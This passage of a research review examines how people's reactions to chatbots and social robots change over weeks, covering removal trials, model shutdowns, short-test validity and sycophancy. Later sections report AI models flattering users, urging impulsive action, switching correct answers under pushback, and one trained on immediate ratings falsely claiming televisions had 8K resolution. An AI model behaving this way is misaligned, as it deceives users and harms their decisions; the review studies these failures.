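The figures in the policy article are therefore percentage points, and they belong to the group that discussed personal matters every day. People who talked to ChatGPT about subjects such as history hardly changed, so routine use alone is not enough to shift preferences. The middle row is a concern, though, because preference for AI also rose by 9.5 points among participants who could talk about anything. That condition is closest to ordinary use, and under a tenth of its conversations were mainly emotional. Those participants' preference for humans fell too, though not significantly more than in the non-personal group. After a month of personal conversations, 72% of people still chose a human.

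Before the conversations began, the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap may have arisen because people left or failed to meet the rules at different rates depending on their topic, since the analysis covers only 981 of the 1,394 who finished the four weeks. Shi and colleagues adjust for starting preferences, which helps but can't correct for every way the remaining groups might differ.

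Because participants answered only at the start and the end, the trial can't show whether the shift accumulated day by day or happened in the first conversation. Two experiments in the same paper make an immediate shift quite plausible. People described a recent emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. That person was a stranger, which makes the AI look better than it would beside a close friend. The experiments also measured preferences immediately after the conversation, while the month-long trial at least shows that the preference lasted through many ordinary days.

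In the same experiments, people rated an AI clearly above a human listener mainly if they had asked for an AI, although another model scored its replies as equally empathetic either way. A trial that assigns chatbots to everyone averages the ratings of people who wanted one and people who didn't. Its ratings will probably be lower than those of people who download a companion by choice, and may change differently over time.

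Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. In light of the Replika trial, that difference seems important.

### Whether memory keeps people interested

Kanda's team thought a social agent that remembers its users would hold their interest longer. After they redesigned Robovie with this in mind, it held a class's interest for weeks.

In Kirk's trial, memory alone had very little effect. About 1,000 participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their feelings and advice it had given. For the other 1,000 or so, the chatbot started afresh each day. Participants rated how much the AI seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, on how those ratings changed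 over the month, or on their psychosocial health. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 2.98 points. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about two points in likeability between emotional and political conversations, so it would probably have detected any memory effect large enough to matter in practice.

Kirk and colleagues provide much stronger evidence than the school trials about what memory alone contributes, because they varied memory at random, while Robovie's two trials differed in many other ways. But Robovie also used its memory to ration new behaviours and secrets. Llama could already compose a new reply to anything, so summaries of last week's conversation added little novelty. The two results are compatible if children came back to Robovie for the next secret.

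Warmth may also have produced some of the effect that people credit to memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm versions rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. A friendly manner apparently makes people feel known, so adding real memory makes less difference.

Memory had few chances to be useful in these conversations, which lasted five to ten minutes and began from a menu. Users can debate UK policy, for example, with an agent that knows nothing about their families. Forgetting matters more to someone who confides in the same companion every night. Several of the young people who ended AI romances had left after their companion lost its memory of them. Kirk's trial did not test this kind of loss, because participants in the group without memory had never had an agent that remembered them.

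## Studies that take the agent away

Researchers can learn what losing an agent does to people only by taking it away from those who are used to it. Removing it can also show what role it had in their lives, which users often can't describe themselves. Karotz's owners, for example, barely noticed it after two months, and people became less aware of smart speakers at home. Usage logs are of limited help, because a log can show that a child spent an hour with a robot but not that she would otherwise have spent it with her brother.

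A removal trial randomly assigns people who already have an agent to keep it or lose it. The difference between the groups afterwards is an estimate of what the agent had been contributing. This design also largely avoids the novelty effect, because little novelty should remain for people who have had a robot for months.

Removing an agent does not simply undo the effects of adopting it. The father who said his house was functioning because of Google Home would probably be worse off without it now than he was before he bought it. A family that kept an outgrown reading robot on a shelf might hardly notice if it were gone.

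### A robot penguin put away for eight weeks

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* reports a trial with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot. It told stories, ran quizzes and asked children to name the feelings of characters in pictures. No child had used it for more than three months. Half the families, chosen at random, hid the robot for eight weeks, while the rest went on as before. If Qrobot had been teaching children to deal with people, those who kept it should have done at least as well socially as those who lost it.

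| Measure | Kept the robot (start → end) | Lost the robot (start → end) | Gap at the end (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | 1.75, favours removal |
| Emotion recognition | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | 1.08, favours removal |
| Empathy | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | 0.90, favours removal |
| Anxiety, rated by guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | 0.92, favours keeping |
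| Anxiety, rated by child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | 2.30, favours keeping |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Lower scores are better for anxiety, and higher scores are better for the other measures. The children who kept Qrobot also gave it 98 out of 100 for usability. If researchers had looked only at usability and anxiety among the children with the robot, they would have considered it a success.

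The difference in anxiety came from improvement among the children who kept their robot, while the scores of those who lost it hardly changed. This is surprising, because if the robot had been keeping the children calm, losing it should have made them more anxious. The robot's benefit may still have been building up, or guardians who were glad to keep it may have rated their children more generously. The gap was larger in the children's own ratings, but 70% of the children needed someone to read the questions aloud, and the researchers treat these ratings as exploratory.

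Social motivation, the drive to seek out and enjoy other people's company, rose by 1.4 standard deviations over eight weeks among the children who lost the robot. Such a large gain calls for caution in a trial that only 37 children finished. Guardians supplied these ratings too, and they knew whether the robot had gone. The emotion test is better evidence because the children took it themselves, judging feelings from pictures of eyes. Both groups took it three times, so practice alone can't explain the difference between them. The children who lost the robot also had a longer history of autism on average (21 months, compared with 15), but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

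Family routines changed as well. Of the 18 guardians in the removal group who finished the study, 11 reported more shared activities such as reading or outdoor play, and nine reported more time with tablets or television. In the third week, one boy began bringing his parents a picture book and saying "Mommy, read". The researchers caution that such changes may account for some of the gains. A third group that kept Qrobot and added the same activities would have helped to separate the effect of the activities from the effect of removing the robot.

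The robot kept no usage record, so the researchers relied on guardians to confirm that it had stayed out of reach, and all 18 said it had.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants might not have expected to feel less lonely without AI, since about 84% of them used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The willingness requirement presumably excluded some of the people who depended on AI most.

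Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations of the starting scores (a difference-in-differences, p = 0.028). If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

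Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.016). It had persisted, but both estimates are too uncertain to conclude that it had grown. Only 442 of the 625 people answered this last survey.

To enforce the break, Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked the list of recent conversations on each person's ChatGPT account, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. For other assistants on a phone, the researchers relied on participants' reports. In the 14-day group, 214 people fully complied, which is 81% of the 263 who completed the final survey of the two weeks and 70% of the 306 originally assigned. The main analysis kept people who broke the rules, so it estimates the effect of being asked to stop, which is probably smaller than the effect of stopping.

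In the one-day group, 74% completed that survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. Correcting for this dropout gave similar results. A grant from OpenAI paid the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favor its product.

The 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations). Their lead in the daily number of social interactions widened over the two weeks, whereas an effect caused by the novelty of going without AI would be expected to shrink. The evidence on time spent socialising is weaker than the abstract suggests. The gap grew significantly from day to day, but the average difference over the period was not significant (p = 0.077). There was no significant effect on working time, mood or broader well-being.

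In their written answers, 41.5% of the 14-day group described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. The chatbot may therefore have reduced time with other people mostly by taking up time and attention, though people may not notice every question they would once have asked a friend.

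Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but hours of daily use made no detectable difference. If displacement builds up over months, trials that introduce a chatbot to new users will tend to miss it. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### Companions that changed or disappeared

Companies also take agents away, or change them so much that users feel they have lost them. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika suddenly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. When users tried it, the companions replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023.

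Posts per day quadrupled after the update, from 93 to 374, so a count of unhappy posts would exaggerate the change in mood. The average daily share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise around the same date in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and updates in general probably don't explain the increase. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but these were only 0.65% of posts after the update.

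A later paper by De Freitas's team covers 54,861 posts and adds OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on Replika's. The starting figure for Replika is about half the 2024 paper's figure for much the same weeks, so the size of the jump depends heavily on how researchers classify posts. Both groups of users described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else".

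Some of the anger over GPT-4o had little to do with companionship. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), about 13% of 1,482 posts showed practical dependence, such as working methods built around the model's quirks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covered a much larger set of posts, of which about 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% concerned the company's response and whether users could trust it. A negative post can therefore express either grief or a customer's complaint. Users also called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, disputes in its title that they had lost empathy. People may have missed a familiar manner more than anything an empathy test would measure.

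OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option after the protests, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. In March 2023, Replika also restored the old companions for people who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such an offer helps by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 51 if the companion turned cold, 39 if it turned cold but users could restore the old one, and 8 if nothing changed. In another experiment, a companion that became better at understanding its user produced slightly more mourning than an unchanged one (21 compared with 14).

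Each person was randomly assigned an update to imagine, so the comparison between these groups is sound. But people may be poor judges of how they would feel, whereas Kirk's participants rated their sadness when their conversations had actually ended.

Users have described stronger reactions to complete shutdowns. When the companion app Soulmate closed, dozens of users contacted the researcher Jaimie Banks, who told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief" even though they knew the chatbot was not a real person. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on humanlike AI led ByteDance and Alibaba to switch off the custom characters in their apps Doubao and Qwen. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen's users also lost their old conversations. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes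 one woman who cried for days over her AI boyfriend.

Shutdowns are more informative than ordinary breakups with a chatbot because the users did not leave out of boredom or for someone else. But the users who contact a researcher or talk to a journalist are likely to be the most upset. The Chinese rules exempted workplace agents, so a survey that had followed users of both exempt and affected agents since before July could have compared the two groups.

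### Discomfort, relief and substitutes

Several things change when an agent disappears, and a removal study measures only their sum:

change after removal = −E + D + R + S + K

E is the effect the agent had been having. D is the discomfort of losing the agent, R is relief, S is the effect of whatever people deliberately put in its place, and K is the effect of knowing what the researchers hope to find.

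Discomfort should fade, so later measurements help separate it from E. One guardian said her child asked for Qrobot a few times but adapted after about a week, long before the final tests. But the Replika posts cover less than a month after the update, which is too short to show how long the distress lasted. Negative posts remained unusually common for nearly all of that time.

Relief is easier to overlook because people who are glad to be rid of a companion have little reason to post about it on forums. In the ChatGPT trial, the 14-day group did not feel more competent and autonomous than the one-day group at the end of the break, but did two weeks later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects take time to develop. Participants may also have been proud of managing two weeks without AI, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how AI had affected them before.

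The effect of substitutes is the hardest to separate from the agent's own effect. If a child turns to his sister because the robot has gone, the robot may have been displacing her, and the change belongs in E. If his parents arrange extra trips to the park to make up for the loss, the effect of those trips belongs in S. Both would raise his social motivation, and a questionnaire can't distinguish them.

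Participants in both trials could tell that their robot or chatbot was gone, so knowledge of the aim could have affected the results. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, so a real drop might not have shown up in the records. But if people understated their use, they may have understated their loneliness too. Replika's users had no experimenter to please, but there was no randomly chosen group to compare them with.

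It might be better to pay the other group to give up something else, such as word games, for two weeks. Both groups would then have a sacrifice to be proud of and free time to fill. They could also earn the same amount, whereas Zhao and colleagues offered an $80 bonus for 14 days without AI and $5.71 for one day.

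## Whether short tests predict long-term results

Trials that run for weeks, or that take an agent away from its users, are slow and expensive, so a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot is more likely to let people try each one for a few minutes and ask which they prefer. Such a test can overstate how strongly people will respond later, rank the two versions wrongly, or miss outcomes, such as dependence, that take weeks to appear.

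A test that overstates people's response can still put the versions in the right order. The response on the first day is B + N, the baseline plus the novelty effect, so the test overstates the later response by N if B stays the same. But the gap between a warm chatbot (w) and a cold one (c) is

R_w − R_c = (B_w − B_c) + (N_w − N_c).

If both chatbots have the same novelty effect, the second bracket is zero and novelty doesn't affect the comparison. The test picks the wrong chatbot only if the one with the lower baseline has a larger novelty effect, and the difference in novelty effects is greater than the difference in baselines.

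Outcomes that develop slowly are a separate problem, because there is hardly anything to measure on the first day. After a week with ChatGPT, participants in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. With scores this low, it would have been hard to tell that week which version of a chatbot made people more dependent. A test might still have identified people at risk, since those who scored higher after a week also tended to score higher at the end (coefficient 0.76).

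Kirk and colleagues found a similar delay in their experiments with warm and cold chatbots. The chatbot's level of warmth affected whether people said goodbye to it after a month of conversations (p = 0.003), but had no detectable effect after a single session (p = 0.842). This fits the idea that attachment needs repeated contact, although people were not randomly assigned to the longer or the shorter study.

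### Projecting a narrowing gap

Kirk's trial also provides the best data on whether a short test would rank two chatbots wrongly. Over the 20 sessions, the warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to about 4, or by 0.36 points a session. If it kept shrinking at that pace, the lead would reach zero about 31 sessions after the first (11 / 0.36), early in the seventh week at five sessions a week. After that, a developer who had chosen the warm version for its engagingness would have the less engaging chatbot.

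The projection assumes the lines stay straight, which a four-week trial can't test. The table shows three curves that all pass through 11 points in the first session and about 4 in the 20th. A negative number means the cold versions lead.

| Shape of the curve | Session 1 | Session 20 | Session 40 | Session 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 | 4.2 | −3.0 | −10.2 |
| Exponential fall towards 0 | 11 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
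| Exponential fall towards 4 | 11 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

On the straight line, the cold versions are almost as far ahead by session 60, after 12 weeks, as the warm ones were on the first day. This is hard to believe, because habituation usually slows over time and people can't keep warming to a formal chatbot at the same rate forever. A curve that flattens is more plausible, and in that case a one-session test would have greatly exaggerated the warm versions' lead but still picked the right winner.

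Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this for four weeks of daily use, but don't show that people would end up preferring the cold versions.

Smaller leads are less likely to last. If the lead shrinks at a constant rate, the 2.6-point lead in engagingness that emotional conversations had over policy debates disappears about 12 sessions after the first, well before the trial ends. A developer can roughly estimate how long a short test's result will hold by dividing the first-day lead by a plausible rate of decline, but estimating that rate takes several sessions of data.

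### Judgements that settle early

For some comparisons in Kirk's trial, a one-week test would have given much the same answers as the whole month. Warm and cold versions were about equally helpful throughout, and people's views of the AI as a tool or a friend had settled by the end of the first week. It is less clear whether a single session would have been enough to measure those views, because the researchers first asked about them after several conversations.

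In one comparison, however, the difference in helpfulness grew over time. Participants rated emotional conversations 4.34 points less helpful than policy debates over the whole month, but a straight-line fit gives a gap of about 1.7 points in the first session and 7 in the last. A one-session test would have shown about a quarter of the eventual difference, and could easily have missed the difference with fewer participants. Short tests can therefore understate differences as well as exaggerate them.

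People form some impressions of a robot quickly and keep them. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot three times, with gaps of three to ten days. The robot had a humanlike face, a mechanical one or a blend of the two. Participants at first found the blended face less appealing than the other two, and repeated contact did not change this. Their view of the robot's competence settled faster than the other impressions measured. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots and virtual agents, people's perception of the robot was set within the first two minutes.

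This is good evidence that a short test can rank robots by their looks. It is weaker evidence about living with one, because the participants were a fairly uniform group of students in Sweden and met the robot only three times. According to the review, the findings may not apply to longer use. Perceived threat fluctuated more than any other impression, so one session may be a poor test of whether people feel safe around a robot.

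Ratings can also look stable because the scale is too coarse. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), most measures of people's relationship with a robot did not change significantly between two sessions. The exception was a slider from 1 to 100 on which participants marked the stage of the relationship, which rose by less than 5%. The researchers suggest that people can express subtler shifts on a slider than on a seven-point scale. Kirk's team used scales from 0 to 100, and the whole month's decline in engagingness for the warm versions was 3.2 points. On a seven-point scale that is

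3.2 × 6 / 100 ≈ 0.19,

less than a fifth of the distance between two neighbouring answers. A small study with seven-point scales would probably have reported no change.

If repeated use changes people's responses to every version of an agent in the same way, a short test will still compare the versions correctly, even though it will misjudge the long-term level of those responses. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found something close to this when 992 people asked language models for advice once a day for five days. One model drew on the participant's earlier conversations, another on a survey completed beforehand, and a third had no personal information. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. This agrees with Kirk's trial, in which memory made little difference.

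But five days are too few to find the kind of convergence Kirk's team found. At 0.36 points per session, the 11-point gap between warm and cold versions would have narrowed by only about 1.4 points between the first and fifth sessions. Even in Kirk's trial, which was twice the size of Akbulut's, the margin of error on the month's average gap was about two points either way. Changes within the same people are easier to measure than gaps between groups, but a five-day study could still miss a trend that would matter by the second month.

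Steady use over two weeks is also weaker evidence of lasting interest than it seems. In a 14-day test of a companion agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recorded 4.16 sessions a day in the first week and 4.10 in the second, a difference well within chance. The standard deviation was about one, whereas it would normally be about two if people averaging four sessions a day opened the app at random moments. Participants were therefore probably following a routine, perhaps one the study encouraged, and a routine can hide fading interest for two weeks.

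### An earlier case: computers in the classroom

Research on computer-based teaching, mostly from the 1970s, offers a historical comparison. The programs set exercises, tutored pupils or ran simulations. They were not social agents, but schools had to decide whether to buy them based on trials that sometimes lasted only a week or two.

*Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills* (Anzalone and Conrad, 1984) reprints a 1983 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Kulik, Bangert and Williams. It covered 51 studies of pupils in the later years of school. In the 48 that reported exam results, computer-based teaching raised scores by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 63rd percentile. The average effect was smaller in longer studies.

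| Length of study | Number of studies | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks or less | 8 | 0.56 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 16 | 0.30 |
| More than 8 weeks | 18 | 0.20 |

If these figures reflect a real decline, a short trial would have overestimated the benefit almost threefold, but it would still have correctly shown that the method using computers was better.

The decline may not be real, though. The standard errors were 0.26 for the shortest studies and 0.08 for the longest, so the difference of 0.36 between their effects has a standard error of about 0.27. The relationship between duration and effect reached only borderline significance (p < 0.10). Kulik, Bangert and Williams thought extended use might weaken the effect, but also that shorter studies might be better controlled and so more accurate. They mentioned that an earlier review had found the same pattern when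 pupils tutored one another. The novelty of the machine can't explain that result, although being tutored by a classmate may also have been novel.

The pattern was also missing at college level. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Based College Teaching*, analysed 54 studies with exam results and found almost no correlation between duration and effect (−0.08). Their measure of duration was crude, since it only separated semester-long studies from shorter ones. Whether the same teacher taught both the computer class and the ordinary class mattered more. The average effect was 0.13 when one teacher taught both and 0.51 when the teachers were different. Studies that differ in length usually differ in other ways too, so anyone comparing short and long studies of chatbots could mistake the effect of another difference for an effect of length. Following the same people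 over time, as Kirk's team did, avoids much of this problem.

### Training on single conversations

Developers use short-term ratings to train chatbots as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *RLHS* that RLHF relies mainly on immediate judgements of isolated interactions. If raters find warm replies more engaging at first, training will favour warmth, even when much of that preference would fade within a month. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may help explain why current models are so sociable and ready to flatter.

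OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and checked ChatGPT at the time. It trained a base model on examples of ideal answers, then applied reinforcement learning with reward signals that included whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. Before releasing a new version, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks and had experts test it by hand. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use with those of other users.

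In April 2025, a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed this process. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. In a later, fuller account, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy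 in check.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The episode shows that a model can do well on users' ratings and still be worse for them. It is weaker evidence that the tests failed because they were short. Expert testers noticed the problem during hands-on testing, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, so the problem did not take a month to discover. A longer A/B test with the same measures might have produced the same favourable result if people had gone on enjoying the flattery. OpenAI mainly needed a different measure, and a test for sycophancy could probably have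 found the problem on the first day.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This change will reduce flattery if people tire of it, as they partly tired of warmth in Kirk's trial, but will still reward it if they don't. The company also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. This second measure doesn't depend on how users' tastes change.

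Its plans also included an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try models before release. Such volunteers are likely to be keen users, so their continued enthusiasm may not predict everyone else's.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose asking people to rate a chatbot's advice only after they have seen the consequences of following it. People who rate advice immediately are rating what they expect to happen, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on these ratings can therefore reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. Someone can better judge a chatbot's television recommendation after buying the television and finding that it lacks the right resolution.

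Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and letting people make bad decisions to collect ratings would be unethical. A language model plays a customer with a particular requirement, who asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A simulated judge compares the conversations only after the simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. Exaggeration can't improve the simulated outcomes as long as they don't depend on how the chatbot described the products, so they need not be perfectly accurate.

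The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid,

so a customer who pays $800 when a suitable television was available for $500 scores 0.625. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

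Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
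|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, though the one that gave worse advice scored slightly higher. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the other chatbot more than a point higher. For the model trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with the quality of their decisions. A developer who saw only the first row of the table would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

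This result shows an expectation gap that the chatbot created and the outcome exposed. It isn't evidence about novelty decay, because the second rating came within the same experiment. Detecting this kind of error depends on whether people have seen the outcome, so waiting a month before asking would add little if the customer still hadn't switched the television on.

The method also requires a result that people can observe. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who asks a companion whether to leave their partner will never find out how the other choice would have gone. Having to live with the decision may also lead them to believe they chose well. Participants in the experiment were spending imaginary money on products chosen by the researchers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, multi-stage consequences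 and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

### Repeated sessions and simulated users

Evaluations with repeated sessions are more direct, and several appeared in 2026, including those by Akbulut's team and the 14-day test of a companion agent. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that language models may cause cognitive, developmental and emotional changes that short interactions do not reveal. They want researchers to combine social science methods with computational analysis of conversations, so that developers can detect harmful patterns while people are still using a model. This approach has not yet been tested. Monitoring for growing dependence would also require analysing people's private conversations over months, which many users might reasonably refuse.

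Most automated benchmarks can't show how a relationship develops. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real conversations to test whether models break rules for the design of social AI. The tested model continues a conversation in which ChatGPT wrote all the earlier replies. This shows how the model responds at one moment, but not how its own replies would have changed the conversation up to that point. A model that flattered its user from the beginning might never reach the argument it is being tested on. *EUDAIMONIA* acknowledges this and calls for studies of how attachment, dependence and engagement change over time.

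Simulated users can supply longer histories at little cost. *LifeSim* (2026) created 120 imaginary users and gave each a sequence of ten events from everyday life, making 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, an assistant has up to 20 turns to work out what the user wants, including unstated wishes that follow from the user's preferences or circumstances. In a version with longer histories, a language model played 100 users through up to ten events, and the accumulated conversation could exceed 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words.

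Simulated users are a sensible way to test whether an assistant remembers that its user is a vegetarian. They can't reveal novelty decay, because a simulated user's interest declines only if somebody has programmed it to. Developers could add habituation rates from Kirk's trial to simulated users and explore how different rates would affect a choice between two versions. But the results would reflect the rates they had chosen, and only real people could show whether those rates were right for a different chatbot.

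A reasonable compromise would be to screen many versions of the chatbot with short tests, then give the best two or three to randomly chosen groups for several weeks. The developer would have to keep counting people who stop using the chatbot. It would also help to include a version that did slightly worse in the short test, because testing only the winners would not show how often the short test was wrong.

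### Helpfulness, honesty and flattery

Even if a short test perfectly predicted long-term helpfulness ratings, it would not show that a chatbot was aligned, meaning that it served the goals and interests it was supposed to serve, because people can rate only what they notice. In Liang's experiment, the immediate ratings were much the same whether the advice was good or bad. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable in Kirk's trial, but that does not show that participants' opinions were correct.

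In that trial, people who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on the AI more than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Meanwhile, they rated their conversations as less helpful relative to the debates. Some extra reliance is natural, since advice about a quarrel with your sister is easier to act on than an argument about tax. But the growing gap suggests that people can defer to a chatbot more even as they find it less helpful. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring reliance directly.

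Short studies have found harmful effects of sycophancy alongside favourable ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, and were more willing to use the models again. The paper also describes research in which sycophantic AI left people less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted it more and thought it less biased. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Asking them after one conversation whether a model is honest would therefore be a weak test.

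Some of these properties can be tested quickly without asking users. Researchers can ask a model factual questions, disagree with its correct answers and count how often it switches to an incorrect one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a study in which models did this in 14.7% of cases. The novelty effect can't distort this figure, because it doesn't depend on users' reactions. Liang and colleagues also used automated tests, on a model trained only on shopping conversations. Its score on a measure of sycophancy was 68.5% before training. The score rose to 70.0% when the model learned from immediate ratings and fell to 66.7% when it learned from ratings given after the outcome. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

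A test with a new account can still miss changes in the model's behaviour as it stores information about its user. OpenAI said that stored memories had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. A model that rejects a new user's mistaken opinion may accept one from a user whose opinions it has stored. Developers could check for this by repeating the automated tests with memories from real or simulated users, which would take hours rather than months.

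Finding out how people change when they talk to a flattering model every day takes longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one of the few experiments on this. Researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI asked it for advice every other day for three weeks and answered surveys after each session, each week and at the end. The paper concludes that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. Even a long-running survey of satisfaction with the AI would not have measured this outcome.

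The trial has a better design for this question than Kirk's, in which warmth and flattery rose together. But it lasted three weeks and focused on people's attitudes to their relationships. It doesn't show whether people who hear mostly agreement gradually stop checking facts or learn to discount the praise. There is even less evidence on honesty. A user who catches an assistant in a lie may trust it less from then on, while one who never catches it may trust it more each week, so their ratings would diverge even if the assistant were equally honest with both.

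Expectation drift could make the problem worse. Someone who has grown used to agreement may find an honest assistant rude, even if they would have liked it had they used it first. Researchers could test this by giving one group a flattering assistant for a month and then an honest one, and giving a second group the same assistants in reverse order. If the first group rated the honest assistant lower than the second group had at the start, flattery would have changed how people judge an honest assistant.
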